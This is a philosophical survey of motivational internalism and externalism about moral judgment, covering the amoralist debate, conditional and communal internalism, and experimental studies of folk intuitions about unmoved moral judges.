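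An unmoved system is very like the woman with the device, since it may apply "wrong" to the same acts as people do without ever having had the motivation that usually goes with the word. If it learned the word from human writing, it also resembles people who learn about colours from conversation. Now suppose that engineers connect its verdicts to its choices so that it avoids whatever it calls wrong, while its answers and explanations stay exactly the same. It would be strange to say that this taught the system what "wrong" means. An internalist could say that the connection turned its verdicts into moral judgments without teaching it anything, but then the analogy with sight no longer helps, because a blind person who gains her sight does learn something. (It is a separate question whether the system's verdicts are about what is wrong or about what people call wrong.)

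### Patrick and Virginia

In *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation*, Svavarsdóttir presents a case without first assuming that the amoralist in it has made a moral judgment. Virginia has risked her social position to help a stranger who faces political persecution. She meets Patrick, who could help someone in the same situation at no apparent risk. When she appeals to his compassion, he wearily says that he isn't inclined to concern himself with strangers. She then tells him that he has a moral obligation to help and that helping would mean fighting an enormous injustice. Patrick readily agrees, but says that he can't be bothered. He isn't deterred by the cost, and he later shows no regret.

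This describes only what an observer could see and hear, so both sides can accept it. An internalist might explain the case by saying that Patrick is insincere, is using moral words in inverted commas, or has some motivation too weak to notice. An externalist can also say that Patrick means what he says and does not care. Svavarsdóttir finds this last explanation the most plausible, but the argument does not depend on it.

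Svavarsdóttir's argument depends on a rule of empirical inquiry. As Wallace summarises it, anyone who wants to exclude an explanation that is not obviously false or defective must justify excluding it. An externalist can take seriously the possibility that Patrick is lying and look for evidence of it, but an internalist must reject the possibility that he makes a sincere moral judgment and is unmoved by it, whatever the evidence. Svavarsdóttir concludes that the burden of proof is on internalists.

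Internalists may say that internalism is true because of what moral concepts are, so no one can sincerely judge an act wrong and not care. But they also use internalism to test theories of moral concepts, and reject those that conflict with it. They can't then defend internalism by saying that it follows from the theories that remain.

Our puzzlement at people like Patrick makes sense even if externalism is true. Svavarsdóttir thinks internalists have mistaken a truth about moral commitment for a truth about moral judgment. Someone committed to morality has to be moved by it, and we reasonably assume that people who bother to make moral judgments have some such commitment, so we are puzzled when one of them is unmoved. She also suggests that we are chilled and amazed by anyone so emotionally impoverished that other people's suffering does not affect him.

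### Why does Virginia keep talking?

Johnson (2001) objects that scientists judge a hypothesis by how well it explains a pattern and don't reopen the question whenever they find an odd case. If internalism best explains how moral judgments usually affect people, internalists may look for another way to explain Patrick. Svavarsdóttir answers that people also investigate single events, such as a mysterious death or a bridge collapse. She grants that internalists may appeal to a wider pattern to support their explanation, but says they may not treat the rival explanation as incoherent. This answer seems sufficient, because even a very strong pattern would not show that an exception is impossible.

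Johnson also thinks Virginia's behaviour makes sense only if internalism is part of how she understands morality. She can see that Patrick has no desire to be moral, yet she appeals to his obligations and would probably go on to describe the cruelty and injustice in more detail. If she thought moral considerations could move only people who already wanted to be moral, she might as well have "argued with a stone".

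But when Virginia first mentions Patrick's obligation, he has told her only that he isn't inclined to concern himself with strangers. Many people who feel little sympathy for strangers still want to do their duty, so she has reason to find out whether he does. If she then describes the beatings and the prisons, she may hope the facts will affect him directly. Svavarsdóttir suggests something similar, and doubts that most people would persist for long with someone like Patrick.

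### What Patrick thinks he has reason to do

When Patrick agrees that he has an obligation, he may or may not also accept that it gives him a reason to help, and Wallace thinks this affects what is wrong with him. If Patrick accepts that the obligation counts strongly in favour of helping but still isn't motivated, perhaps because he is depressed, he is irrational by his own standards. If he denies that the obligation gives him any reason to help, any mistake he is making is about reasons.

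Wallace thinks the second description suits a cynic better, and it also suits Brink's sceptic, who grants that an act is wrong and asks what that has to do with her. Wallace does not think such people misunderstand the word "wrong". But most of us raise children to treat moral considerations as reasons and cite them as reasons in arguments. Someone who had no idea of this would be missing something about how people use morality.

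Skorupski (2001) doubts that Patrick can separate obligations from reasons so easily. If Patrick fails to do his duty, he is blameworthy. But it isn't reasonable to blame someone for doing what he had most reason to do. So if Patrick thinks he has a duty to help, he should conclude that helping is what he has most reason to do. Patrick could reject the claim about when blame is reasonable, perhaps because he thinks blame is just a useful way to control people. Skorupski thinks it debatable whether Patrick would then understand what blameworthiness is, and so whether he would be making moral judgments in the full sense.

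Svavarsdóttir is not sure that either step is right. Someone might coherently think that blaming people is never reasonable, but that they still have duties, which we should encourage them to fulfil in other ways. Even if Skorupski is right about reasons, internalism does not follow. Skorupski accepts that Patrick could conclude that he has most reason to help and still ask, "what is that to me?"

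Skorupski therefore agrees with Svavarsdóttir that Patrick refutes internalism, but denies that what he lacks must be a desire to be moral. Suppose a driver who is low on petrol thinks he should stop at the next station, but drives past it because he is tired. Something has gone wrong between his thought and his action, but we don't need to say that he lacked a desire to do what he had most reason to do. Svavarsdóttir accepts this for the driver and for severely depressed people, but thinks some differences in how people act, think and feel are best explained by a difference in what they want. She offers the desire to be moral only as a working hypothesis.

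### Two defences of simple internalism

Externalists point out that amoralists call the same acts right and wrong as everyone else, and infer that amoralists understand moral judgments. Bromwich argues that this inference relies on the doubtful assumption that anyone who can apply a word correctly fully understands it. In an example Bromwich takes from the philosopher Tyler Burge, Albert can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, that most would collapse under a person's weight, and that many memories of sitting on them are delusions. Albert applies the word correctly without fully understanding what a sofa is.

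Bromwich is right about this, but Albert's misunderstanding is obvious once he talks about sofas, whereas Patrick need not say anything odd about morality. He can explain why persecution is unjust, recognise a bad argument about it and apply the same principles to a new case. Bromwich acknowledges the difference and says that internalists can appeal to other views to explain why Patrick's lack of motivation matters. For instance, if noncognitivism is true and a moral judgment is a motivating attitude, an unmoved person has not made one. This explanation is not circular, but it will convince only people who have independent grounds for noncognitivism.

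Bromwich also tries to reverse the burden of proof. Patrick has a twin sister, Patricia, who did not know about the persecuted strangers. When Virginia tells her that she has an obligation to help them, Patricia agrees and helps. Bromwich says that now the externalist rules out in advance the explanation that Patricia's judgment necessarily moved her.

The two cases are not quite parallel. Someone who rejects internalism can accept that Patricia's judgment moved her without help from any desire, which Skorupski thinks often happens. They must still reject the further claim that the judgment could not have failed to move her, but nothing Patricia does is evidence for that claim. Svavarsdóttir thinks a desire was probably involved, but she treats this as a psychological hypothesis that evidence might overturn.

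In *The challenge of amoralism*, Milevski argues that Hare's reply to the amoralist begs the question if it defines moral judgments as judgments that motivate. Milevski instead tries to rule out amoralists by considering what sincerity requires. A person who sincerely asserts a moral judgment must accept it, and Milevski argues that accepting it requires some motivation. Suppose Peter convinces Michael that it is wrong to eat animal products, and Michael says that the evidence persuades him but gives him no motivation to stop. Milevski thinks that Michael is taking inconsistent attitudes to the same evidence. If the evidence is good enough for Michael to accept the judgment, either it must motivate him or he must admit that he does not really accept the judgment.

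Externalists can accept the claim about sincerity and reject the claim about motivation. Peter's evidence is about what farming does to animals. If Michael finds that he doesn't care, he has learned something about himself, but Peter's evidence is no weaker. Milevski replies that externalists have no independent way to show that anyone accepts a moral judgment with no motivation at all, because self-reports are unreliable and a motive may never lead to action. This makes amoralists hard to identify, but it gives no reason to think that everyone who accepts a moral judgment has some motivation. Milevski also has to accept that a person could sincerely defend a moral view for years and then be surprised to learn that she had never really accepted it.

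### Is this a stalemate?

Internalists and externalists can agree about everything that Patrick, an imagined person, says, does and feels, and still disagree about whether a state of mind that leaves him indifferent counts as a moral judgment. Adding details to his story will not help unless they already agree on what a moral judgment is.

But Svavarsdóttir's position is stronger. Internalists often reject a theory of moral judgment simply because it would allow someone like Patrick to exist. She has given a good reason not to do this, and neither Bromwich nor Milevski argues independently that he is impossible. Internalists can still defend a theory of moral judgment on other grounds and then conclude from it that Patrick has not made a moral judgment.

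Externalists must also answer Lenman, who asks what the amoralist's belief that something is good amounts to if it makes no difference to anything she wants. They can point to differences in what she infers and what she would say, but a person who was only reporting other people's views might infer and say many of the same things. Externalists therefore need to explain what the belief is about, and they disagree about that.

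Both sides usually assume that ordinary people share one concept of moral judgment, which either includes motivation or does not. Smith made this assumption in *The Moral Problem*, which implied that philosophers who analysed moral concepts differently were wrong about the concepts they themselves used. By 2024 Smith had dropped the assumption and allowed that ordinary moral thinking may be more varied than the book supposed. If it is, one person may correctly say that Patrick judges he ought to help, and another may correctly deny it, because they mean different things by "judges". Surveys of how people describe someone like Patrick can provide some evidence of whether their concepts differ, and research on psychopaths and people with brain injuries can show whether anyone is really like him.

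## Is the link to motivation conditional, or a fact about communities?

Many internalists now accept that somebody can make a sincere moral judgment without feeling motivated to act on it. Some, such as Smith, say that a judgment must move anyone who is in a suitable condition. Others say that it need not move the person who makes it, as long as moral judgments used to move her or do move the people around her.

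### Judges in the right condition

Depression is the usual reason for weakening the thesis. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a woman who becomes deeply depressed after a traumatic experience and says that she no longer wants to do what she believes morality requires. Psychologists examine her with lie detectors, brain scans and behavioural tests, and the results suggest that she has kept the belief and lost the desire. If this is possible, simple internalism is false. Björklund and colleagues give the general form of the weaker thesis, conditional internalism, which can be put like this:

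> Necessarily, anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it, provided that she is C.

Internalists disagree about what C should be. Noncognitivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard take C to be psychological normality. They can say that a moral judgment is a disposition to be motivated, and that depression may block this disposition from taking effect. Similarly, a man who loves swimming may have no urge to swim while he has flu, but we wouldn't conclude that he has stopped loving it.

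Smith and Christine Korsgaard take C to be practical rationality, as in Smith's practicality requirement. But Lenman suspects that this only relocates the problem, because someone could also judge that helping is rational and be unmoved. Smith could reply that judgments about what is rational move people insofar as they are rational, which applies the same condition again. Or he could reply that they move everybody, which is simple internalism about judgments of rationality. Repeating the condition may be harmless, since being rational plausibly includes wanting what one thinks it rational to want. But then the thesis seems to be mainly about rational people and not about moral judgment.

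For John McDowell, C is a kind of moral perceptiveness, so an unmoved person has not fully seen what the situation calls for. Jonathan Dancy and Russ Shafer-Landau also think that moral beliefs can motivate people without a separate desire, but they doubt that anyone can say in general, without stating a tautology, when such beliefs must motivate.

Every version of conditional internalism risks being a tautology. If "normal" means "in a state in which moral judgments motivate", the thesis is trivially true. A less obviously circular definition can still make it too weak. Suppose normal people are those with the usual human desires, including a desire to be moral. Then every normal person who judges that she ought to help has some motivation to help, but externalists can agree with that. To disagree with externalists, internalists have to define C without mentioning moral motivation, and then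 explain why a moral judgment must motivate anyone who meets the definition. Patrick, who couldn't be bothered to help a persecuted stranger, is a difficult case for them because they need to say what is abnormal about him apart from his indifference.

Weakening internalism also weakens the case for noncognitivism, because a judgment that motivates only under certain conditions may be an ordinary belief, as Brink's complaint about Smith's version of internalism suggests.

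### Did internalists give up too easily?

*Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson* (Eggers 2015) argues that the simple thesis does not need to be modified, and Bromwich also sees no need to modify it. Critics usually describe people who fail to act on their moral judgments and say they have no motivation to, but these people could still have a weak motive, as Milevski also pointed out. Some may deny having a motive only because they think "motivation" means a felt urge. Real depression may not be a good example either. Björklund and colleagues mention Michael Cholbi's argument that depressed people do not lack moral motivation in the way that philosophers assume.

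Eggers adapts a thought experiment of Hume's to distinguish a weak motive from a missing one. Hume imagined a being with no concern for others who must choose between the prosperity and the ruin of nations. It would be unable to choose, whereas even a selfish human being would choose prosperity if nothing else was at stake. In Eggers's version, a man who thinks lying is wrong chooses between a world where people are honest and one where they often lie. He will not live in either, nobody will reward or punish his choice, and choosing takes almost no effort. He has no compassion for the inhabitants and no prior desire to do what is right. Externalists seem committed to saying that he cannot choose. Eggers finds it more plausible that he would choose the honest world, simply because he thinks it morally better.

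This is a better test than the usual examples because it removes the competing motives. But it is hard to imagine a man with no compassion and no desire to do right, and readers who expect him to choose honesty may be imagining someone more like themselves. An externalist can reasonably say that such a man might as well toss a coin. The test also requires a broader thesis than simple internalism. Under simple internalism, someone who judges lying wrong may be motivated to stop others from lying rather than to avoid it herself.

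### People who stopped caring and people who never cared

Björklund and colleagues compare two people who claim that a life of service is good. One used to live that way but now cares only about herself. It is natural to say that she has kept her opinion but lost her motivation. The other has never cared about anyone else, and it is less clear that she holds the opinion.

Deferred internalism is meant to explain this difference. It holds that, necessarily, a person who judges that she ought to do something is either motivated to do it or suitably connected to other moral judgments that do come with motivation. On one version, these are her own earlier judgments, so somebody who has never been morally motivated cannot make moral judgments. On another, they can be other people's, so Patrick could judge that he ought to help even if no moral judgment had ever moved him, because such judgments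 move Virginia and most of the people they know. Jamie Dreier accepts either connection.

Blackburn grants externalists that individual amoralists are possible, but he thinks internalism is right overall because amoralists are possible only against a background in which ethics normally motivates people. It's not obvious how this fits with noncognitivism. If Patrick's judgment that he ought to help consists in a desire-like attitude, he has to have that attitude himself, and it isn't enough for Virginia to have it.

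The communal version gets most of its support from imagined communities in which nobody is moved. Dreier describes people who apply a certain word to helping, honesty and fidelity, much as we apply "right", but are repelled by whatever they apply it to. It would be strange to translate their word as "right". Lenman imagines a planet called Amorality. Its universities have morality departments, where "moral scientists" discover and record the moral facts out of curiosity, and the results never affect anyone's desires or actions. Lenman finds the story preposterous and argues that it should not be if externalism is true.

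Externalists could try to explain the absurdity by appealing to human nature. They might say that goodness is so closely connected with human flourishing that beings like us could hardly know what is good and not care. Lenman replies that this would make a single human amoralist absurd too, and Brink thinks such people exist.

Lenman concludes that a single amoralist is impossible as well, but this does not follow even if a whole planet of amoralists is impossible. A forged banknote depends on the existence of real money but is not real money itself. Jon Tresan mentions a proud shopkeeper who frames the first banknote she earns. That banknote also depends on a practice of buying and selling, but it is real money even if nobody ever spends it. Lenman treats Patrick's judgment like the forgery, while communal internalists treat it like the framed banknote, and the impossibility of a planet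 of amoralists would not show which comparison is better.

Joshua Gert and Mele replied to the story of Amorality with a planet called Alpha, whose inhabitants have a strong genetic tendency to want to do whatever they ought. A worldwide catastrophe makes all of them listless. They continue to make moral judgments, but these no longer move anyone. This seems possible, so a community can apparently make moral judgments while none of its members is moved by them. Alpha still has a history of moral motivation, though. Björklund and colleagues note that some externalists, including Svavarsdóttir, think we can imagine amoralists without any such history. Matthew Bedke, who defends a modest internalism, suspects that these externalists are tacitly assuming one.

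Bedke's own example, Amoralsville, has no such history. A dictator there severely punishes most of the things we consider wrong, and the residents keep their contracts and help people in need purely out of fear. Then they pick up our radio signals and learn to use moral words as accurately as we do. Talking about obligations becomes a fad, but the residents never give any weight to what they call their obligations. Bedke thinks they are not making moral judgments. We can't explain this the way Lenman explains Amorality, by saying that the words have no content, because the residents learned them from us.

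But the radio also makes the example less decisive. On Dreier's view, an unmoved judge may only need a connection to a practice in which moral judgments often motivate people. The residents are connected to ours, as is a language model that learned moral words from human writing. Until communal internalists explain which connections are enough, we can't tell from their thesis whether anyone in Amoralsville makes moral judgments.

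### What moral judgments are for

Bedke explains these cases by proposing that one purpose of moral judgments is to motivate the people who make them. This uses Ruth Millikan's account of biological functions. The function of a heart is to pump blood because animals have hearts today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. A heart that cannot pump is defective, but it's still a heart. Bedke argues that moral practices similarly survived because they helped people cooperate, for instance by keeping promises even when cheating would have benefited them. Moral judgments could contribute to this only if they helped get people to act.

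On this view, Patrick makes a moral judgment, but it is defective. The residents of Amoralsville make no moral judgments at all, because their moral talk never had the purpose of motivating anyone. Bedke thinks this is an advantage over externalism, which can say that Patrick is morally defective but not that his judgment is. "Defective" has a limited sense here. The purpose of Patrick's judgment gives him no reason to help, just as the purpose of a car's ignition gives nobody a reason to start the engine.

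Bedke suggests that moral judgments have this purpose necessarily, as water is necessarily H₂O, even though we need evidence to discover it. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and produces a community of people just like us, who argue about right and wrong and help one another because they think they should. They did not evolve and nobody designed them, so their judgments have no purpose. Bedke's thesis has the strange implication that they make no moral judgments, although Patrick does. Bedke replies that our intuitions about the swamp people may change as we learn more about how morality evolved. Bedke also considers a revised thesis, on which any state similar enough to our moral judgments is also a moral judgment. The revision is more plausible, but it leaves open whether a state that never motivates anyone could be similar enough.

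### Planets and moral beliefs

Tresan's comparison with Tuesday beliefs suggested that the link between moral judgment and motivation may be only a matter of labelling. Björklund and colleagues report another of Tresan's analogies, which is closer to the moral case. Necessarily, a planet orbits a star, because we don't call something a planet unless it does, not because planets have a special nature that forces them to. (Astronomers do speak of rogue planets, but the analogy uses the stricter sense.) If the Earth drifted off into space, it would be the same ball of rock and metal but no longer a planet.

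According to Tresan, internalists often overlook the possibility that "moral judgment" works like "planet". They notice that we would not say the people of Amorality have moral opinions, and infer that moral opinions must be states that produce motivation.

Björklund and colleagues call Tresan's alternative "non-constitutional internalism" because the motivation need not be part of the judgment or produced by it. Tresan defends a communal version, in which a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with the same content come with motivation in the believer's community. The belief can be an ordinary one that motivates nobody without a desire. Cognitivists can therefore accept internalism without changing their account of what moral beliefs are about, and noncognitivists can no longer use internalism to refute cognitivism.

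It follows that if everyone permanently stopped caring about morality, our beliefs about cruelty could stop being moral judgments without changing in any other way. Tresan is willing to accept this kind of result. If the parts of your car had come together by chance in a world without minds, they would have formed the same object, but it would not have been a car. This result makes it much less important whether Patrick judges that he ought to help, because his belief could be the same as Virginia's, and just as accurate, whether or not we called it a moral judgment.

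Elizabeth Radcliffe finds a similar view in Hume, on which a belief counts as a moral judgment only if a suitable feeling caused it. Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, objects that people can also reach moral beliefs without the feeling, by reasoning from other beliefs or accepting what somebody tells them. This seems right, since a man who concludes from a general principle that he ought to pay a small tax may feel nothing about it.

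### Internalism about intuitions, externalism about beliefs

Kauppinen thinks that internalists are right about moral intuitions and externalists about moral beliefs. An act can seem wrong to a person who does not believe that it is, just as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal to someone who has measured them and believes that they are equal. Kauppinen calls this seeming a moral intuition and argues that it consists in an emotion, such as guilt or impartial anger, which motivates by itself. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. On this account, he can't because turning Jim in does not seem right to him.

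Moral beliefs often have the same cause as motivation, though they do not motivate by themselves. If ignoring the man on the stairs seems wrong to you, that intuition both moves you to help and inclines you to believe that you should. This gives externalists a good explanation of some changes that Strandberg found difficult to explain. Smith describes a friend from graduate school who was a utilitarian until arguments convinced him that he could sometimes favour his family. Kauppinen suggests that the arguments probably appealed to the friend's intuitions about particular cases or principles. If so, they could have changed his motivation and his belief together, even if he had no general desire to do what is right.

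A belief that does not come from an intuition can still put rational pressure on a person to act. Kauppinen thinks someone who fully grasps what "ought" means is irrational if her belief that she ought to help does not move her. But people can have beliefs involving concepts they only partly understand. Someone can believe an object is spherical while seeing only a few of the implications. A person with a similarly limited grasp of "ought" might believe she ought to help because others tell her so, and be unmoved without being irrational.

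One objection is that philosophers who have considered dozens of trolley cases still have intuitions about the next one but no longer feel anything. Kauppinen replies that they have either a very calm emotion or only an inclination to believe, left over from earlier intuitions. The suggestion that they have a very calm emotion is as hard to check as the claim that every amoralist has a motive too faint to notice. Kauppinen's account also offers internalists less support than it may seem to, because their thesis is about moral judgments, which the account treats as beliefs.

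| View | Unmoved people it allows to judge | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Simple internalism | None, though a motive may be weak or unnoticed | Anyone who judges and has no motivation at all |
| Conditional: psychologically normal | People with depression, apathy or exhaustion | An unmoved judge whose mind works normally |
| Conditional: practically rational | People who are practically irrational | An unmoved judge who is fully rational |
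| Conditional: morally perceptive | People who do not fully see what matters | An unmoved judge who does see it |
| Deferred: personal | People who used to care | An unmoved judge who has never cared |
| Deferred: communal | Lifelong amoralists among people who care | Moral judgments in a community where nobody has ever cared |
| Bedke's purposivism | Lifelong amoralists, whose judgments are defective | Moral judgments that do not have motivating as a purpose |
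| Tresan's non-constitutional internalism | Amoralists whose community is moved by the same beliefs | Moral judgments in a community that those beliefs do not move |
| Kauppinen's split | People who are irrational or only partly grasp moral concepts | Moral intuitions that do not motivate, and unmoved believers who are rational and fully grasp moral concepts |

### Could internalism be an empirical discovery?

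Most internalists have held that their thesis follows from the concept of moral judgment. But some treat it as a claim that psychology could support or refute. If they are right, amoralists could be conceivable even though there are none, much as people could once conceive of water as an element.

Jesse Prinz draws on research about moral development, emotion and how people experience breaking rules. He concludes that moral judgments are dispositions to have emotional reactions, and that these reactions motivate people. Gunnar Björnsson argues that sadists, depressed people and fictional amoralists are weak evidence against internalism when it is part of a broad empirical theory like this. That seems fair for fictional amoralists, because they show only what we can imagine. Real people who made moral judgments without being motivated would be stronger evidence, though a theory that explained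 nearly everyone else might still be worth keeping, with an exception for them.

An empirical internalist cannot reject a rival theory of moral judgment merely because it makes amoralists conceivable. Collecting the evidence is also difficult. Björklund and colleagues report Kauppinen's worry, from an earlier article, that researchers' views about internalism will affect how they interpret their data. For example, a researcher will see Patrick as an exception to internalism only if they count his state of mind as a moral judgment.

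*How to Dissolve the Moral Problem* (2024) proposes treating moral beliefs as dispositions and "believe" as a vague word. Patrick is disposed to say that he ought to help, and perhaps to criticise bad arguments to the contrary, but he is not disposed to help or to feel guilty about not helping. If "believe" is vague in this way, he may be a borderline case, with no definite answer to whether he believes that he ought to help.

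## How do people untrained in the debate describe an unmoved judge?

Internalists and externalists both appeal to what people would ordinarily say about someone who judges and does not care, but philosophers do not agree on what that is. Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, report that 45 of the 102 metaethicists in a 2009 survey by the website PhilPapers accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 37 towards externalism. The 2020 PhilPapers survey covered philosophers in every field. Of the 1,429 who answered this question, 41.0% favoured internalism and 39.3% externalism, and 11.7% were undecided. Externalism seems to be gaining ground. In comparable departments, support for internalism fell from 34.9% in 2009 to 29.6% in 2020, while support for externalism rose from 29.8% to 33.2%. (These percentages are lower because they also count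 philosophers who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough.)

Philosophers also have theories to defend, which give noncognitivists a reason to find Patrick impossible and many moral realists a reason to find him possible. Björnsson and colleagues therefore think it is worth asking people who have no such theory. If most of those people agreed, philosophers who disagreed with them would have some reason to suspect that their own theories had shaped their intuitions.

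### A psychopath who "really understands"

Shaun Nichols published the first experiment of this kind in 2002. Twenty-six undergraduates read about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has no emotional reaction to hurting people and has killed for money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. When Nichols asked whether John "really understands" that hurting others is morally wrong, 85% said yes. Nichols took this to count against Smith's practicality requirement, because John seems rational.

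Björnsson and colleagues repeated the study word for word with 93 people recruited online, and only 48% said yes. Among 40 American college students the figure was 50%.

They also found problems with the design. The philosopher Richard Joyce had already pointed out that nothing in the story makes John practically rational in Smith's sense. Even without an emotional reaction, John might have a slight motive not to hurt people, which is all simple internalism requires. Participants who wanted to hold a murderer responsible may have been reluctant to say that he didn't understand what he was doing. Finally, internalism is about what a person judges or believes, and "understands that it is wrong" could mean only that John knows people generally consider it wrong.

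### Could Anna think she ought to give?

Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, asked instead whether a person could think she is morally required to give money while being "not motivated at all, not to any extent" to do so. Their 176 participants, almost all students, read about Anna, who is in this state when she watches a television programme about a famine in Sudan. Other versions of the story added a detail about Anna's mental health, and one described a whole society of people like her.

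| Who is unmoved | "Yes, it could be the case" |
|---|---|
| Anna, with no further details | 76% |
| Anna, mentally healthy | 79% |
| Anna, apathetic | 60% |
| Anna, deeply depressed | 79% |
| Anna, a psychopath | 42% |
| Everyone in a society | 72% |

Most participants thought that an unmoved Anna could make the judgment, which counts against simple internalism as an account of their concept of moral judgment. The results also fit poorly with conditional internalism, which predicts that people will say Anna can make the judgment if she is depressed but not if she is healthy.

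The story about a society is a weak test of communal internalism, since people who are unmoved by famine might still be moved by their other moral judgments. So Strandberg and Björklund asked another 101 students about a society whose members are never motivated to do any of the things they classify as morally required. Lenman found a case close to this one, the planet Amorality, preposterous, but 81% of the students said that the people in this society could really think they were required to do those things.

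The psychopath is the exception, mainly because participants who had never studied philosophy answered no by 58 to 31. Those who had studied it answered yes by 42 to 40. Most of the untrained participants accepted that the depressed Anna, who is equally unmoved, makes moral judgments, so the psychopath's lack of motivation probably doesn't explain their answer. Strandberg and Björklund suggest that they thought someone incapable of empathy could not make moral judgments at all.

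Strandberg and Björklund co-wrote the 2014 article, which also criticises this study. One worry is that participants may have imagined Anna with some faint motivation, though the instructions and questions stated very clearly that she had none. A better criticism concerns the word "could". People sometimes say that something couldn't be the case when they mean only that it is very unlikely given what they know. This would explain the "no" answers, but most participants said yes.

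### Two identical phones

Björnsson and colleagues wrote a new story about Anna, who lacks compassion and empathy. She classifies acts as right and wrong like everyone else, but this never influences her choices. In a shop she must choose between two identical phones at the same price, and the cashier tells her that if she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She thinks that not choosing it would be a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong". But she has not "even the slightest impulse or desire" to take it, and later feels no guilt. Since she would give up nothing by doing right, we can't suppose that a selfish motive has outweighed a weak moral one.

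Separate groups said whether Anna "understands", "believes" or "herself thinks" that it is wrong not to choose the left phone. The researchers then varied the story, and 33 to 88 people answered each question.

| What the story says about Anna | Understands | Believes | Herself thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn, and feels guilty afterwards | 85% | 80% | not asked |
| Listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% | not asked |
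| Lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% | 49% |
| Indifferent, with no reason given | 55% | 36% | not asked |
| Calls acts wrong only because most people do | 51% | 45% | 20% |

In the original story, changing the verb from "understands" to "believes" lowered the share of yes answers by 30 percentage points. Björnsson and colleagues give more weight to "believes" and "herself thinks", because internalism is about belief rather than understanding. But with about 80 people in each group, neither 46% nor 49% differs reliably from half.

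The last row matters most for interpreting the others. This Anna makes what Hare called inverted-commas judgments. Externalists and internalists agree that someone who only reports what other people call wrong has not made a moral judgment. Yet 45% of participants said she believes that it is wrong not to choose the left phone, about the same share as for the Anna who lacks empathy. When people say that somebody "believes" an act is wrong, they may mean only that she can tell what others would say about it, so we can't assume that the 46% in the original story were attributing a moral judgment to Anna. Likewise, people who say that a chatbot believes lying is wrong may not think it makes moral judgments.

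Björnsson and colleagues tentatively conclude that most people have an internalist concept of moral judgment, and that externalists have more reason to worry about bias. But the answers about what Anna "herself thinks" fell from 49% to 20% when she was only following other people's usage. Participants evidently noticed the difference when the question was about her own view. This makes it harder to dismiss the 49%, most of whom presumably did not mean that Anna was repeating what others say. The figures for this question suggest that people are divided, not that they are mostly internalists. (In a Swedish sample of 77 people, however, only 32% said that the original Anna herself thinks it wrong.)

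Participants were also more willing to say that Anna believes it is wrong when they had an explanation of her indifference (46%, compared with 36% without one), although the difference could be due to chance. Conditional internalists can say that a personal crisis blocks the motivation a moral judgment would normally produce. Externalists can explain the pattern too. If someone shows no sign of caring, and we don't know why, we may suspect that she doesn't believe what she says. Learning that she is listless removes some of the suspicion. This would also help to explain why Strandberg and Björklund, who asked whether Anna could have made the judgment rather than whether she had, got as many yes answers for a healthy Anna as for a depressed one.

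Björnsson and colleagues also tested whether wanting to blame Anna leads people to say that she understands. In one version she tries out a rifle sight by shooting a hiker, and in another by shooting a parked motorcycle. If it did, more people should have said that she understands when she kills someone, but 58% said so about the hiker and 62% about the motorcycle.

### Knowing without believing

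Shields (2016), in *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect*, argues that the important difference is between verbs like "know" and "understand", which imply that the belief is true, and verbs like "believe" and "think", which do not. In one story, a shop's till charges Jane $15 for headphones that cost $150. Her friend Sandy says it would be wrong to buy them at that price. Jane agrees, says she doesn't care at all if she does what's wrong, and buys them. In a similar case, participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7. They agreed strongly that Jane "knows" she shouldn't buy the headphones (average 6.0) but mostly disagreed that she "thinks" so (2.7).

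This is surprising, because most philosophers assume that anyone who knows something also believes it. Some participants seem to reject this assumption in Jane's case. In the Swedish sample, the same people answered both questions, and 62% said that Anna understands. At least 30% must therefore have said both that she understands that it is wrong and that she does not think it is wrong.

People may mean that Jane knows what others call wrong. To test this, Shields wrote stories about abortion and marijuana in which the characters acknowledge that there is no moral consensus. Shields analysed only the answers of the 77 participants, out of 400, who themselves thought the act wrong, because it would be odd to ask the others whether Jane "understands" that it is wrong. The difference between "understands" and "believes" remained. An internalist could still say that Jane is working out what other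 people's principles imply, as Nadia may have done about pork, but Shields doubts that participants had anything so complicated in mind.

Another possible explanation is that people associate feeling more closely with moral belief than with moral knowledge. Shields found some support for this. Participants were slightly more likely to say that Jane felt guilty about buying the headphones if they read that she "believes" it is wrong than if they read that she "understands" it is wrong.

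### Thick and thin belief

Buckwalter and Turri, in *In the Thick of Moral Motivation*, think that people use "believe" for two states. Someone with a thin belief just represents something as true and stores it as information. A thick belief also involves something more, such as liking the fact, endorsing it emotionally, openly asserting it or acting on it. An earlier study used the example of Karen, whose parents taught her that the Earth is the centre of the universe. She still accepts this, but in a physics exam she marks "the Earth revolves around the sun" as true. Nearly half of the participants said that Karen knows that the Earth revolves around the sun but does not believe it. Buckwalter and Turri would say that she has only the thin belief.

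They tested the distinction with a story about Michael, a conscientious sandwich-shop worker who becomes bitter after his boss repeatedly passes him over for promotion. He remembers all the reasons to be honest, but he has lost any motivation to be and lies about his overtime. Only 17% said that Michael believes he ought to tell the truth, but 76% of another group said that "at least on some level" he thinks he ought to. The difference was smaller for a politician who has stopped caring about the poor (60% and 78%). It also appeared for a copy editor who has stopped correcting comma splices (65% and 87%), so it is not limited to moral judgments.

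Buckwalter and Turri conclude that internalists are right about thick belief and externalists about thin belief, and that their dispute is merely verbal. They also argue that charity is a poor test because a duty to help the poor leaves people some choice about when to help, so participants may think the politician has already done his share. By contrast, years of honesty don't give anyone the right to lie about overtime.

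The two questions about Michael are hard to compare because they differ in more than the verb. In the original story about Anna and the phones, "believes" and "herself thinks" got almost the same answers, and Shields found that people mostly denied that Jane "thinks" she shouldn't buy the headphones. So the words "at least on some level" probably explain much of the result. Buckwalter and Turri showed that people do not say yes to this question about everyone, since only 6% did so for a politician who had never supported the poor. But some participants may have meant that Michael half believes he should be honest, or has not quite stopped believing it. In a version of the story where he knew of no morally valid reason against being honest, the share who said yes fell from 76% to 55%, which is not reliably more than half.

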